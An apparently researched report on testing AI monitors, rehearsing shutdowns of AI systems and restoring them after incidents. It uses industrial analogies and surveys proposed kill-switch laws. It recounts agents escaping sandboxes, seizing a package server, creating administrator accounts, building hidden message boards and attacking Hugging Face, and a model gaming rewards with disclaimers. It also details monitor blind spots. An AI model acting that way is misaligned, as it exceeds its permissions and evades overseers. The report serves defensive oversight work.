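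The probe in Zhou and Tao's experiment passed its preliminary check but then failed because the researchers read it in the wrong place. A planted case should therefore enter the live system where real activity does, and the test should continue until a named person has received the alarm.

That brings back the problem of fatigue. Suppose the company plants 100 cases a month in the invoice system with the second check. About 81 of them will reach the clerk, alongside 16 real alarms and 40 false ones, so 59% of the alarms the clerk sees will be tests. The clerk would soon learn that any given alarm is probably either a test or a false alarm. If the monitor raised fewer false alarms, tests would make up an even larger share.

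Most test alarms should therefore go to a separate channel, where software checks them against a list of what the testers planted. A few should still reach the clerk unannounced, to test whether the clerk responds. Two or three a month would be enough for practice, and the testers should tell the clerk right after each response that the alarm was a test.

The sorting must depend on that list alone. An alarm from an evaluation is not a test alarm, because the agents may be doing something nobody planned. A rule that sent every alert from ExploitGym to the test channel would have automated OpenAI's mistake of 27 June.

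People's dismissals of alarms need testing too. Each month, a second reviewer could judge 50 of the alarms that the clerk dismissed, without seeing the clerk's reasons. This would catch a habit of dismissing real alarms, but if real alarms are as rare as in the example, it might take many months to find a wrongly dismissed one. Mixing in a few planted cases would give an answer sooner.

Finally, testers should time both the whole response, from the agent's action to the moment the agent stops, and each step within it, because a fast monitor is of little use if nobody reads its alarm for two hours.

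OpenAI is adding automated probers that regularly test whether its controls work, and tripwires that rely on deception. A tripwire might be a fake password that no legitimate task requires. Agents doing legitimate work should almost never touch a tripwire, so it can have a far lower false-alarm rate than a monitor that has to interpret behaviour. However, it only catches agents that come across it.

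### The rules since August

Under its new procedure, OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting something worrying. The most severe alerts, such as those for a likely breach of a critical security boundary, page the safety, security and research teams at any hour. These teams should then pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers the page.

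The main improvement is that a severe alert should now stop the run unless somebody can show that the alert is wrong. In June, the default was to continue. Tracing an alert to an evaluation would no longer be enough to let the run continue, since the scanning on 27 June was real whatever had started it. However, the rule would have helped only if the monitor had rated that alert as severe.

Such a rule is practical only when there are few false alarms. If each of the 2,018 alarms in the invoice example took half an hour to resolve, they would take about 1,000 hours a month, the full working time of six people. The 56 alarms that remain after the second check would take 28 hours. If a team can examine only a small fraction of its severe alerts, it will have to pause nearly everything or, more likely, start calling alerts false too readily.

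Monitoring also takes a lot of computing power. According to OpenAI, it takes roughly 20% as much as running the models being monitored, though this varies widely between workloads. This gives developers a reason to monitor selectively. OpenAI previously focused its monitoring on the uses it considered most dangerous. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For Astra, a later model that may have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI extended the requirement to every use of the model as an agent.

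Before the incidents, Anthropic had also saved effort by generally running automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts, after the runs had ended. It watched some high-risk evaluations in real time. If a company reviews a tenth of its transcripts with a monitor that catches 90% of bad runs, it has a 9% chance of finding any particular bad run.

OpenAI claims that its present system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Like its replay of the attack, this is a judgment made in hindsight. The claim is plausible, because OpenAI found that the agents were often very explicit in their written reasoning about what they were doing. But it matters just as much how many pages the same system would have sent about harmless runs in those weeks, since that would have determined how seriously the staff took this one. Staff must also decide what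 to do after a page, and on 27 June they had an accurate alert and decided to let the run continue.

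## Rehearsing the shutdown of systems in use

Staff who act on an alarm may have to stop a system that is serving customers and has work half finished. They can rehearse this, but rehearsing on a live system interrupts real work and may leave it hard to repair.

### What each stop leaves running

An operator could stop the invoice agent at four levels, and at each of them something may carry on.

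| Level | What the stop ends | What may carry on | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | The agent's own processes | Payments already sent, scheduled jobs, programs the agent started | The company |
| Account | The agent's access to the bank or the records | The agent itself, and anything it can do through another account | The company or the bank |
| Model service | Every agent that uses the model through this provider | Commands the harness has already received, and copies of the model that other people run | The model's provider |
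| Data centre | All computing in the building | Copies in other buildings, and instructions already with other systems | The building's operator |

Feldgoise and colleagues call whoever has technical control at a level its "intervention owner", and note that this may not be the developer. The company that runs the invoice agent can't switch off the model service, and the model's provider can't recall a payment from the bank. Different incidents also need different stops. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, blocking an account or a network address may be enough. An agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broad stops by different owners, and a company learns little about those by rehearsing only the narrow blocks.

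The levels also help explain the NCSC's August advice to be able to cut both an agent's network access and its link to the model. If only the link to the model is cut, the agent can't decide on anything new, but its harness may still carry out the last command. Cutting network access stops that command from reaching the bank, though the agent may go on changing files on its own machine if its link to the model still works. According to DIGIT, the NCSC also wants named people to be responsible for an agent's activity in higher-risk uses. Infosecurity Magazine reports that formal guidance will replace this interim advice.

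Gulf News warns that a quiet dashboard may make a problem seem over while connected services are still processing earlier instructions. A rehearsal of the invoice agent's shutdown should therefore include asking the bank what it received in the hour after the shutdown.

### How a rehearsal can do harm

Services that seem separate may depend on the same model. The invoice company might use one model to draft payments, answer suppliers' questions and check payments for fraud. If a rehearsal stops the model, all three fail together. The company loses its fraud check just when staff need it most, because they have started making payments by hand. The usual precaution, a backup provider, doesn't help if that provider uses the same model.

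A stop can also leave an action half done. Suppose the agent sends payments in a batch and updates its log after every 50. A stop at a random moment leaves, on average, about 25 payments that the bank has received but the log doesn't show. If somebody then reruns the batch from the log, the company pays those suppliers twice. The company can prevent this by giving each payment a unique number that the bank will accept only once. Testers can use a dummy bank to check that this works before they stop anything real.

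The worst case is a shutdown that also disables the tools for reversing it. Engineers may need the model they have just shut down to diagnose faults, or the program that restarts the service may run on the machines they have switched off. Facebook's 2021 outage disabled the tools its engineers needed to fix it, although nobody there was rehearsing a shutdown.

### The Facebook outage of 4 October 2021

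Rappler reported that Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for more than six hours, cutting off billions of users. Santosh Janardhan, Facebook's vice president of infrastructure, gave the company's account in *More details about the October 4 outage* (2021).

Facebook's data centres communicate over a private network of cables called the backbone. Engineers often take part of it offline for maintenance. During one such job, someone issued a command to assess the backbone's available capacity, and the command disconnected the entire backbone. An audit tool should have blocked the command but had a bug.

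The disconnection set off another failure. Facebook's smaller sites run name servers, which give other computers the addresses of the company's services. These sites announce their own location to the rest of the internet, but a site withdraws its announcement if it can't reach the data centres, because its connection is probably faulty. With the backbone down, every site did this, so other computers couldn't find the name servers even though they were still running.

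Engineers could not get into the data centres remotely, because both the normal connection and the separate "out-of-band" connection for emergencies were down. The loss of the name servers had also broken many of the internal tools they used to investigate outages. Data Center Dynamics' *Facebook blames major outage on maintenance work* adds that employees were locked out of their offices. Facebook sent engineers to the data centres, but it had designed the buildings to be hard to enter and the equipment to be hard to alter, even with physical access.

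Once the backbone was working again, the engineers restored services gradually. Individual data centres were using tens of megawatts less power than usual, and a sudden return of traffic could have caused new crashes or damaged electrical systems. The engineers knew how to manage this from "storm" drills, in which the company takes a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. But no drill had simulated the loss of the entire backbone.

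The drills mainly covered the return to service, and they were useful for that. They couldn't easily have revealed that the recovery tools depended on the backbone, because when one region is offline, engineers can still use the tools and connections in the others. More drills of the same kind would probably not have helped. A simple test might have helped, in which an engineer blocked the normal network on one laptop and tried to do the recovery work through the emergency route. That test would have missed the problem if the emergency route itself relied on the backbone, and Janardhan doesn't explain why the route failed.

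The audit tool had a hidden fault that showed up when the tool was needed. Engineers could have looked for it on an isolated copy of the network by giving the tool commands it should refuse. Johnny Young, a security expert quoted by Communications of the ACM, found it alarming that the tool could be a single point of failure. His concern is reasonable, because even a well-tested tool will sometimes miss a bad command, and here one missed command took down the whole network.

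The name servers' rule makes sense when one site is faulty, but not when it makes every site withdraw at once. An off switch can have the same weakness. With a keep-alive signal of the kind Mark Nitzberg suggested for AI chips, a failed transmitter would stop every chip, including any that engineers needed to repair it.

Janardhan thinks the extra security was worth a slower recovery from a rare outage. AI developers may well make the same choice, because they have to protect their models from theft. If they do, they need to know how long an engineer takes to reach the machines, and they can only find out reliably by sending one.

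### From a table-top exercise to a full stop

The safest rehearsal is a table-top exercise, like the one RAND reported. Feldgoise and colleagues list questions that would make a good script: where the incident is coming from, what the least disruptive way to end it is, who is responsible for doing that and how to contact them, and how anyone will verify that it worked. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* adds the question of whether the vendor or the customer's head of IT decides to stop an AI that is built into business software. Participants can make the exercise more realistic by ringing the data centre at 3 a.m. and asking who is able to cut the power, but this doesn't test whether the power would go off.

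Stopping one agent tests the equipment and does little harm if the agent is idle or its work is easy to repeat. It can miss faults that occur only in groups. Homeland Security News Wire therefore insists that organisations run its "stand-down drill" with agents working together as a team, and that they give agents no access to their systems until sure that the agents will stop. Suppose a stop command fails to reach one agent in a thousand, independently. A test on one agent will pass 99.9% of the time. With 1,200 agents, roughly the number that used the message board at OpenAI, the chance that all of them stop is

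0.999^1,200 ≈ 30%.

On average, one or two would keep running.

Teams of agents can also undo a stop without any agent resisting it. Many systems keep a shared list of jobs and give a stopped agent's job to the next free agent. If an operator stops an agent halfway through a fraudulent payment, another agent may finish it. To test for this, testers should start the drill with jobs in progress and check that the jobs stop along with the agents.

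Service providers can rehearse on a small share of traffic by switching off the model for some users and sending their requests, say 5% of the total, to a backup. This involves real customers and real dependencies, but only a few at a time. The main danger is becoming overconfident after a pass. If the model normally answers 1,000 requests a second and the backup can handle 400, the backup will easily handle 5%, or 50 a second. In a full stop, it would receive two and a half times as many requests as it can handle, and more if programs that got no answer tried again. Testers can spot this problem by measuring the backup's load, since 5% of traffic would already use an eighth of its capacity.

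Only a full shutdown tests everything at once, including shared recovery tools and dependencies that nobody has written down. It is also the only rehearsal that can cause an outage like Facebook's. An operator should therefore wait until the smaller rehearsals have succeeded, then choose a quiet hour, such as a Sunday morning, with engineers already at the machines and a tested plan for the restart. Announcing the date lets customers prepare, which makes the rehearsal safer but less like an emergency. Customers who don't prepare are still better off discovering their dependence on the model during an announced rehearsal than during an incident.

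### Closing the valve part of the way

Process plants compromise by testing emergency valves only partially. Such a valve may stand open for months, and a common worry is that it has stuck. Closing it fully would halt production, so operators close it partway and then reopen it, as reactor operators do with main steam valves.

If the valve moves, it isn't stuck at that point, and at least some of the equipment that drives it works. But only a full test would show whether the valve travels the whole distance, closes fast enough against a full flow, and seals tightly. As with the reactor valves, a partial test could also become a full one by mistake.

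For an AI service, the partial movement might be a brief slowdown, a pause of a few seconds, or the removal of one of an agent's permissions. Operators could do any of these every day with little disruption. But these tests are evidence that the real shutdown works only to the extent that they use the same equipment. If the slowdown and the shutdown are separate programs, a thousand successful slowdowns are almost no evidence that the shutdown works. Where possible, the partial test should send the real shutdown command through the real route and reduce only its scope.

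A limit set for a rehearsal has to be removed afterward. If plant engineers limit a valve's travel with a metal block and forget to remove it, the valve can't close in an emergency. Similarly, if an operator limits the stop command to 5% of traffic for a rehearsal and leaves the limit in place, the next emergency stop will leave 95% of the traffic running. The safest design is a limit that applies to a single command and then expires.

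Some partial tests can happen automatically. IT Brew quotes Jim Sherlock of ProCircular, a cybersecurity company, who recommends login credentials that expire after a set time so that agents "don't operate in perpetuity". If an invoice agent's access to the bank ended every evening, the company would have daily evidence that the bank refuses expired credentials. The company would still have to test whether it could revoke credentials before they expired, and whether the agent could finish or safely abandon a batch when its access ended.

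### What the proposed laws require

American lawmakers have proposed several rules on AI shutdown since July 2026, none of which is yet law. The proposals mostly concern whether a developer has an off switch and who may order its use, and they deal much less with testing.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would have the Secretary of Homeland Security require large developers to maintain the ability to stop a model from running, end users' access, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down. It would apply to systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, and to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. The Secretary could order a shutdown after a serious incident, and a developer that disobeyed would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

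The bill does not require anyone to test any of this. The Secretary would verify a shutdown by audit, inspection or similar means, but only after ordering one and receiving the company's confirmation. The first real evidence of whether an off switch works might therefore come in an emergency. The bill does call for voluntary standards on shutting systems down, which could recommend rehearsals. It also excuses a technical defect that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering it, so a company that found a broken switch in a drill could avoid a penalty by repairing it in that time. This protection is sensible, because without it companies would have a reason not to look for defects.

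The bill directs the Secretary to consider whether an intervention could disrupt critical infrastructure, and whether to take gentler steps, such as slowing a system or moving dependent work to a backup or an earlier version. These provisions cover real interventions, but the same concerns apply to rehearsals. The bill doesn't directly address accidents caused by tests. It defines the incidents that companies must report, and that allow the Secretary to order a shutdown, as events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing".

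This exclusion could cover the attack on Hugging Face, which began in an evaluation. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and a regulator could argue that OpenAI had lost control of its environment, but the bill has no such definition for "other structured testing". The text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so its drafters probably didn't have such a case in mind. It makes sense not to count an agent that resists a stop inside a sealed drill as a reportable emergency, but lawmakers could end that exemption as soon as a test affects anyone outside.

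Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. In mid-September, WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) described action before the November elections as unlikely. Feldgoise and colleagues still listed such requirements as proposals on 12 November.

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also require a kill switch on advanced models, but would let the companies decide whether to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, and Senator Rand Paul objected. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports arguments about whether to require a switch, but none about who would test it or how. Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced a bill of the same name in the House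 on 24 September, according to McEachran's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026).

California has gone further on testing. Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order of 18 September gave officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend whether state law should require a kill switch, with an independent organisation continually verifying that it works. The order did not require a kill switch itself, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* notes. Random Length News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports that the order also called for a definition of critical incidents that would include the Hugging Face attack.

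The resulting recommendations would require developers to demonstrate that they can shut models down in an emergency, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. This could mean anything from stopping one copy in a laboratory to fully stopping a public service, and the difference matters greatly for safety and cost. Licensed verification organisations would turn the state's standards into test procedures, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. In an emergency, the state could also order an immediate shutdown, using the least restrictive measure that removes the threat. The reported recommendations include no similar limit for tests.

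There may be no one to do the verifying for some time. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports that the state has until May 2027 just to publish the criteria for organisations that want to apply. Auditors may also find it hard to stay independent. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that they are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies they assess. The experts suggest that the state consider assigning auditors to companies itself, which would reduce this pressure.

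On 23 November, Newsom said that his administration had drafted legislation and that he wanted it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). Legislators return on 7 December.

### Whether full tests should be compulsory

The best argument for compulsory full tests is that partial tests miss faults that only a full stop can find, and companies have a reason to avoid looking for them. A full stop interrupts paying customers and may embarrass the company, while much of the benefit goes to other people. If every company had to run the tests, none would lose customers by being the only one to go offline. The planned interruption needn't be long. One hour a year is about a ninth of the downtime allowed for a service that promises 99.9% availability.

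However, an hour's shutdown may last longer than planned, as Facebook's engineers found. Some of the harm would also fall on people who had no say in the test. Paul, who was objecting to kill switches themselves, asked whether doctors would have to build one into software that analyses prescriptions. A compulsory full test makes his concern more pressing, because the software might stop working when nothing was wrong with it. A worldwide stop may also be impossible to test in full. Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security, speaking to IT Brew, compared it to shutting down the internet. A test of one provider's service would show nothing about copies of a model that other people run.

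Whether full shutdown tests should be compulsory probably depends on which system the rule covers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's internal research systems, where a full stop would delay experiments but not interrupt customers' services, provided the two are properly separated. OpenAI halted much of this work for 11 days after the September escape, so it could clearly manage an hour's rehearsal. These systems also run capable models with reduced safeguards, so a broken off switch could do the most damage there. Compulsory full tests of these systems seem well justified.

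For public services, a rule requiring an immediate full stop could do more harm than it prevents, at least until providers know what depends on their models. Regulators could start by requiring a team drill, a test on a small share of traffic and proof that the emergency route works without the normal network. They could then extend the test one region at a time. They could require a full stop only once hospitals and other critical users have shown that they can manage without the model for longer than a restart is likely to take.

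## Returning to normal operation after a test

It is easy to rush bringing a system back after a test or a full stop, because the testers already have their result and other people want the machines. In July 2026, OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations two days after finding that someone or something had taken over one of its servers. Agents were back on the internet within about a day.

### The steps of restoration

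Suppose the company turned off the payment hold for an hour while it tested its invoice agent's off switch. A careful return to normal would go like this.

1. Hold the system still and keep the evidence. The agent stays stopped while an engineer copies its logs, files and messages to a place where no agent can alter them.
2. List what the test changed. The testers turned off the hold, issued a temporary password and redirected some alarms. The agent may also have left notes, scheduled jobs or new accounts, and comparing the system with a copy from before the test can reveal those.
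3. Undo each change and have someone else check it by its effect. A colleague feeds in a suspicious payment, with the dummy bank connected, and sees whether the hold stops it.
4. Find the cause of anything that went wrong, including why nobody noticed sooner.
5. Get approval from a named person who has seen the list and doesn't suffer from a delay.
6. Restart in stages, with somebody watching more closely than usual.
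7. Before the restart, write down what would make the team stop again, and check that the stop works.

The order of the steps matters because cleaning up destroys evidence. The procedure might take twenty minutes after an uneventful proof test, but it could take weeks after an escape, with most of that time spent on the fourth step.

### The valves at Three Mile Island

At about 04:00 on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Emergency pumps started as designed, but two closed valves further along the pipes blocked the water. Staff had closed them two days earlier for a routine test of the emergency pumps. An operator noticed the closed valves after eight minutes and opened them.

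The presidential commission on the accident could not establish why the valves were closed. Perhaps nobody had reopened them after the test, or operators closed them by mistake in the first moments of the accident, or somebody closed them from outside the control room. A light for each valve showed that it was closed, but a maintenance tag covered one of the lights, and nobody could explain why the operators had missed the other.

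Investigators disagreed about how much this mattered. In April 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission listed the closed valves among six failures that had led to the damage. The presidential commission later concluded that eight minutes without emergency water had no significant effect on the outcome, though it added to the operators' confusion. The later view is more convincing because the core was damaged mainly by a relief valve that stuck open and let cooling water escape for more than two hours, while the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency supply. The relief valve had opened within seconds, before the emergency pumps could have made a difference. The added confusion may still have done some harm, since the operators were already struggling to understand their instruments.

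If the valves had been closed since the test, the plant ran for two days and through several changes of shift without a safeguard that its staff had just tested. A second check could have prevented that. The invented off switch with the best interval between tests carried a total risk of 0.0045 unmet demands a month, and somebody needed it 0.1 times a month. If testers also leave it disabled after 3% of tests, that adds

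0.03 × 0.1 = 0.003

unmet demands a month, two-thirds as much again. A second person who catches nine lapses in ten reduces the addition to 0.0003. If that person sees the first tester's signature, assumes all is well and catches only half, it is still 0.0015.

The second check should therefore use different evidence from the first. Two people reading the same panel can both miss a light hidden by a tag, but someone who walks to the valve can see its position. American nuclear regulators tightened their requirements for independent checks after the accident.

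### A restart that nobody had tried for years

On 28 February 2017, an Amazon engineer was investigating slow billing for S3, the company's online storage service. According to Amazon, the engineer meant to take a few servers offline but mistyped part of the command and removed many more. Two central subsystems, including the index of where every object was stored, lost so much capacity that both needed a full restart.

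S3 could tolerate the loss of some servers, and Amazon had a procedure for restarting the subsystems. But Amazon had not fully restarted them in its larger regions for many years, and S3 had grown enormously in that time. Restarting them and checking that the index was intact took longer than expected. The trouble lasted from 09:37 to 13:54 Pacific time.

The engineer was doing maintenance, not running a test, but the outage shows how a restart can develop a hidden fault without anyone changing it. Suppose the invoice company's restart procedure checks every record, at a tenth of a second each. The check takes 17 minutes for 10,000 records but 28 hours for a million, and the staff may discover this only when suppliers are already waiting for their money.

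Afterwards, Amazon changed its tool to remove servers more slowly and blocked it from reducing capacity below a set minimum. It also brought forward work to divide the index into smaller parts, which are easier to restart and to test. An AI operator can measure how long a restart takes on a copy, but the copy has to be about as large as the current system.

### OpenAI's restart of July 2026

OpenAI's technical report on the attack on Hugging Face includes enough timestamps (in UTC) to compare OpenAI's July restart with the steps above. The server that supplied software packages to agents failed late on 4 July. At 19:50 on 5 July, responders opened a security incident after finding unusual activity on the server. A rebuilt server was running by 01:16 the next morning, less than five and a half hours later.

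The responders handled the first steps fairly well. They took the old server offline and preserved its storage. Building a new server was also safer than cleaning the old one, because a cleaned machine may still contain something nobody found.

Over the next day, they removed a login that many agents had shared, blocked the requests that had let agents become administrators, and limited what else agents could ask the server to do. They also reported the flaw, which was serious, to the server's maker.

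But the server still stood between the agents and the outside world, and it had another flaw that nobody at OpenAI knew about. Agents had used it to reach the internet since 26 May, well before any of them became its administrator. Investigating how they had taken over the server would lead to the repairs OpenAI made. If investigators had also asked why the agents had taken it over, OpenAI might have removed the server altogether, as it did after 20 July. By then the company had much better evidence of the danger, but some of that evidence was available in time, because an internal team had seen agents reach the internet in late May.

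At 12:56 on 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed. The report doesn't identify who made them. If engineers were checking the server, three attempts were far too few, and if agents made them, agents were still looking for a way out. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, agents reached an outside website.

The models had not been restored either. Replacing the server removed the old messages, but agents running the research model kept what they had learned while the message board and the route to the internet were both open. They had a new message board on the rebuilt server within 63 hours. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for improvising ways to communicate, and thinks this probably made the idea come to them more readily.

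OpenAI has since said it will clarify who may approve a restoration, which suggests this was unclear in July. Its account does not describe any closer monitoring after the restart. The alert that finally led OpenAI to stop the evaluation came on 19 July.

### How long to watch

A team can estimate how long the closer watch should last from how quickly agents found a way out before. Suppose they take m days on average, with the same chance in every hour. The probability of seeing nothing in w days is then

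exp(−w/m).

If m is 2 days, roughly the time between the rebuild and the next escape, a leaking sandbox has a 61% chance of going one day without an escape and a 5% chance of going six. A watch should therefore last about three times as long as the agents are likely to need to escape.

The number of agents matters as much as the number of days. Ten agents running for a day produce 240 agent-hours, a total that 20,000 agents reach in 43 seconds. A small first stage can find crude leaks without much danger, but the closest monitoring has to continue into the first days at full scale.

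Agents can also leave behind things that other agents later use. On 19 July, agents from a different research model found key material and code that earlier agents had stored in a readable part of the package server, and used them to regain administrator access. The earlier runs had stopped days before, but nobody had cleaned up after them because nobody knew what they had done.

On 20 July, responders ended six programs that agents had set up, disabled 311 storage areas used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They then began rebuilding the whole affected cluster. After a run like this, testers who list only their own changes will miss nearly all of the changes that need to be undone.

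### Restoring the model

Developers can restore a model by going back to a version saved before the problem began. Anthropic did this in February 2026, discarding three days of training on Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic, the model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was earning a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic changed the training environments before continuing. Without that change, the model would probably have learned the same habits again.

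This lost little work because staff noticed quickly. At OpenAI, agents left their first message on the package server on 12 May, but responders didn't find the takeover until 5 July. Going back to a version from before that message could have discarded up to 54 days of training. The problem may also have started before the first known sign. OpenAI has since traced the first file that agents wrote to the server to 20 April, three weeks before that message.

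Training environments may need restoring too. Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month in April while it rebuilt the software that ran them. Each environment's team used the time to test and repair it. Rewards had to follow an agreed specification, and every repaired environment had to pass a new review before another training run. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments and reinstated them only after repair.

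That figure doesn't show how many flawed environments the review missed, though Anthropic says it missed some. One way to estimate the number is a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose one team reviews 1,000 environments and correctly flags 100, and another team, working independently, correctly flags 80. If 64 appear on both lists, the first team found 64 of the second team's 80, or 80%, so the total is about 100/0.8 = 125. Together the teams have found 116, so about nine remain. If both teams tend to overlook the same faults, the true number is higher.

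OpenAI instead locked its research model away. By 23 July, it reported that it had shut down all work on that family of models and locked their weights, and on 25 July it stopped training and using any models derived from the research model. OpenAI (2026) announced on 28 July that it had deactivated and encrypted the model. The next day, staff found another version from the same family still in light use. A developer needs a complete list of a model's copies before it can lock the model away, and compiling that list may be most of the difficulty.

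One advantage of locking a model away instead of deleting it is that researchers can still study it. Anthropic could not have rerun its own incidents without the models involved.

Neither remedy helps with models that nobody suspects. In August, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the journalist Alex Heath that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". The newsletter thezvi infers that either the problem extended beyond models exposed to the message board, or OpenAI had not reverted its other models to earlier versions. Both could be true. The agents that regained administrator access on 19 July were running a different internal model, so locking up one model would not have been enough.

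OpenAI took a stricter line in September, when a model in training got onto the internet. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the company as saying it would not resume training that model, even though its reward system had correctly penalised the behaviour. That decision seems right, because the penalty had not prevented the behaviour and further penalties might have trained the model to hide it.

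### What each company required before restarting

After July, both companies set conditions for resuming work.

| Restart | Stated condition | What remained unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research workloads, from late July | A separate decision on each workload, under new controls | Many workloads still awaited stronger isolation in mid-August |
| OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, 28 August | Evidence from smaller runs that the model behaved and the safeguards worked | No published threshold for enough evidence |
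| Anthropic's external cyber evaluations, by 31 August | Evaluators commit to a set of safety practices | The inquiry into why the models misbehaved |
| OpenAI's frontier training, 1 October | The known gap closed and further attempts to break out completed | Outside verification, and when internet access may return |

Immediately after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters if the models could execute code or use tools with internet access. According to its post of 18 August, OpenAI restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then considered each workload in turn. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

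Reviewing each workload separately prevents one mistaken approval from restarting everything, but it can miss dangers that workloads share. In July, agents in separate evaluations came into contact through the same package server, which a reviewer looking at only one evaluation might have considered harmless. Someone therefore also needs to review the shared services, some of which OpenAI removed.

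OpenAI prioritized moving safety and alignment work to the new environments. That makes sense, because the results help the company decide what else can resume. But the attack in July came from a safety evaluation, so "safety work" can include some of the most dangerous runs. OpenAI partly addressed this concern by applying its strictest controls to all cyber-related work.

According to OpenAI's later post on Astra, the largest run restarted on 28 August. Requiring evidence from smaller runs is better than requiring a fixed waiting period, since two weeks could pass without anyone learning anything. Without a published threshold, though, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI restarted the run because the evidence was good or because enough time had passed.

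### The September pause

In its August post, OpenAI said it had designed its new controls so that compromising one workload or supporting service would not by itself open a way to the internet. In September, a gap in a single supporting service opened a way to the internet. The new controls had evidently not covered every service. The condition for restarting had been partly a claim about how the controls were designed, and a measurement from inside the sandbox might have found the gap.

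Sources disagree about when this happened. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives 2 September, while Business Standard and Diario TI give 20 September, citing OpenAI's report. The later date is almost certainly correct, because OpenAI says, in a passage quoted by The Tribune, that it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. NDTV may have left off the final zero.

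The 11 days may slightly overstate how long the wider pause lasted, because OpenAI stopped the affected run first and "subsequently decided" to pause the rest.

Monitoring worked much better than in July. According to Business Today, it flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But OpenAI had restarted training with an automatic stop that didn't work, and Business Standard reports that its failure led to confusion about whether the run should have stopped at all. Triggering the stop on a harmless run beforehand would probably have exposed the fault, and a written stopping condition would have settled what to do.

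OpenAI decided not to restart again until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had made further attempts to break through its own defences. It now blocks the gap at two independent layers. The further attempts exposed many other weaknesses, which the company says it repaired before resuming.

Diario TI, citing Interesting Engineering, reports that the agents found fewer flaws as the search went on. This is moderately good evidence that the system had improved, but the agents may have reached the limit of what they could find. OpenAI expects future models to discover more. A search by a different kind of model, or by people, would help distinguish these explanations.

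Training resumed without live internet access. This goes further than any single repair because it removes a whole class of connections instead of just the one an agent happened to use. Staff still need some external connections to operate and monitor the experiments, so the isolation isn't complete. OpenAI says the policy will last until better safeguards justify wider access, but according to Diario TI it has not specified which safeguards.

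According to OpenAI's November account of its procedures, a model needs a safety review before it can advance from research to internal use, and another before release. The company's internal safety group may review these decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them. OpenAI says only that they "may" do so, which leaves it unclear which restarts need approval from anyone outside the research teams.

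### Anthropic's return to testing

After its own incidents, Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused internal ones. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The company told Axios (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*) that the training pauses were meant to give it time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes.

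During the pause, Anthropic searched its recent internal evaluations for escapes. It found no case of a model breaking through its sandbox to reach a forbidden outside resource. It did find various misconfigurations that models had used, though without compromising anything outside the sandbox. The company was still fixing these on 31 August, when its internal cyber evaluations were already running again. It had moved the riskiest evaluations to stronger isolation, so the remaining faults may have been in the others.

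When external evaluations resumed, Anthropic had also not finished investigating why its models had misbehaved. It published its longer assessment later, in September. Restarting before the cause is known can be reasonable if the safeguards would work regardless of the cause. For example, a sandbox with no internet connection protects outsiders whether the model is reckless or confused. The argument is weaker for evaluations that need internet access, because their safety depends partly on how the model behaves. Anthropic required a separate decision for those evaluations.

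It resumed training more cautiously. Most reinforcement learning had restarted by the end of August, but some high-risk environments stayed off pending human review, and others pending an improved classifier. Keeping these off let the rest restart before the work was finished.

Strict conditions can still leave something out. In April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet criteria before returning to its old job. Most had done so by early summer. The company now says this effort did not cover evaluations, especially those run by outside firms, which is where its incidents occurred. Someone who didn't help write such criteria should review what they cover.

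### Which repairs outsiders had checked

Outsiders have confirmed some of the details. OpenAI says the package server's maker worked with it to reproduce the flaws and test the fixes. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the stolen credentials when OpenAI got in touch. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to check key findings, but CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's lawyers, so it was not fully independent.

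There is also good public evidence about the Brotli flaw that OpenAI's agents found in September. The maintainers released corrected versions, and the developers of Node.js, a widely used program that includes Brotli, issued their own updates. Diario TI reports that researchers at the security company Imperva then exploited the old version. This evidence confirms that the flaw was real and that a correction exists, but it does not show that OpenAI's research systems are now secure.

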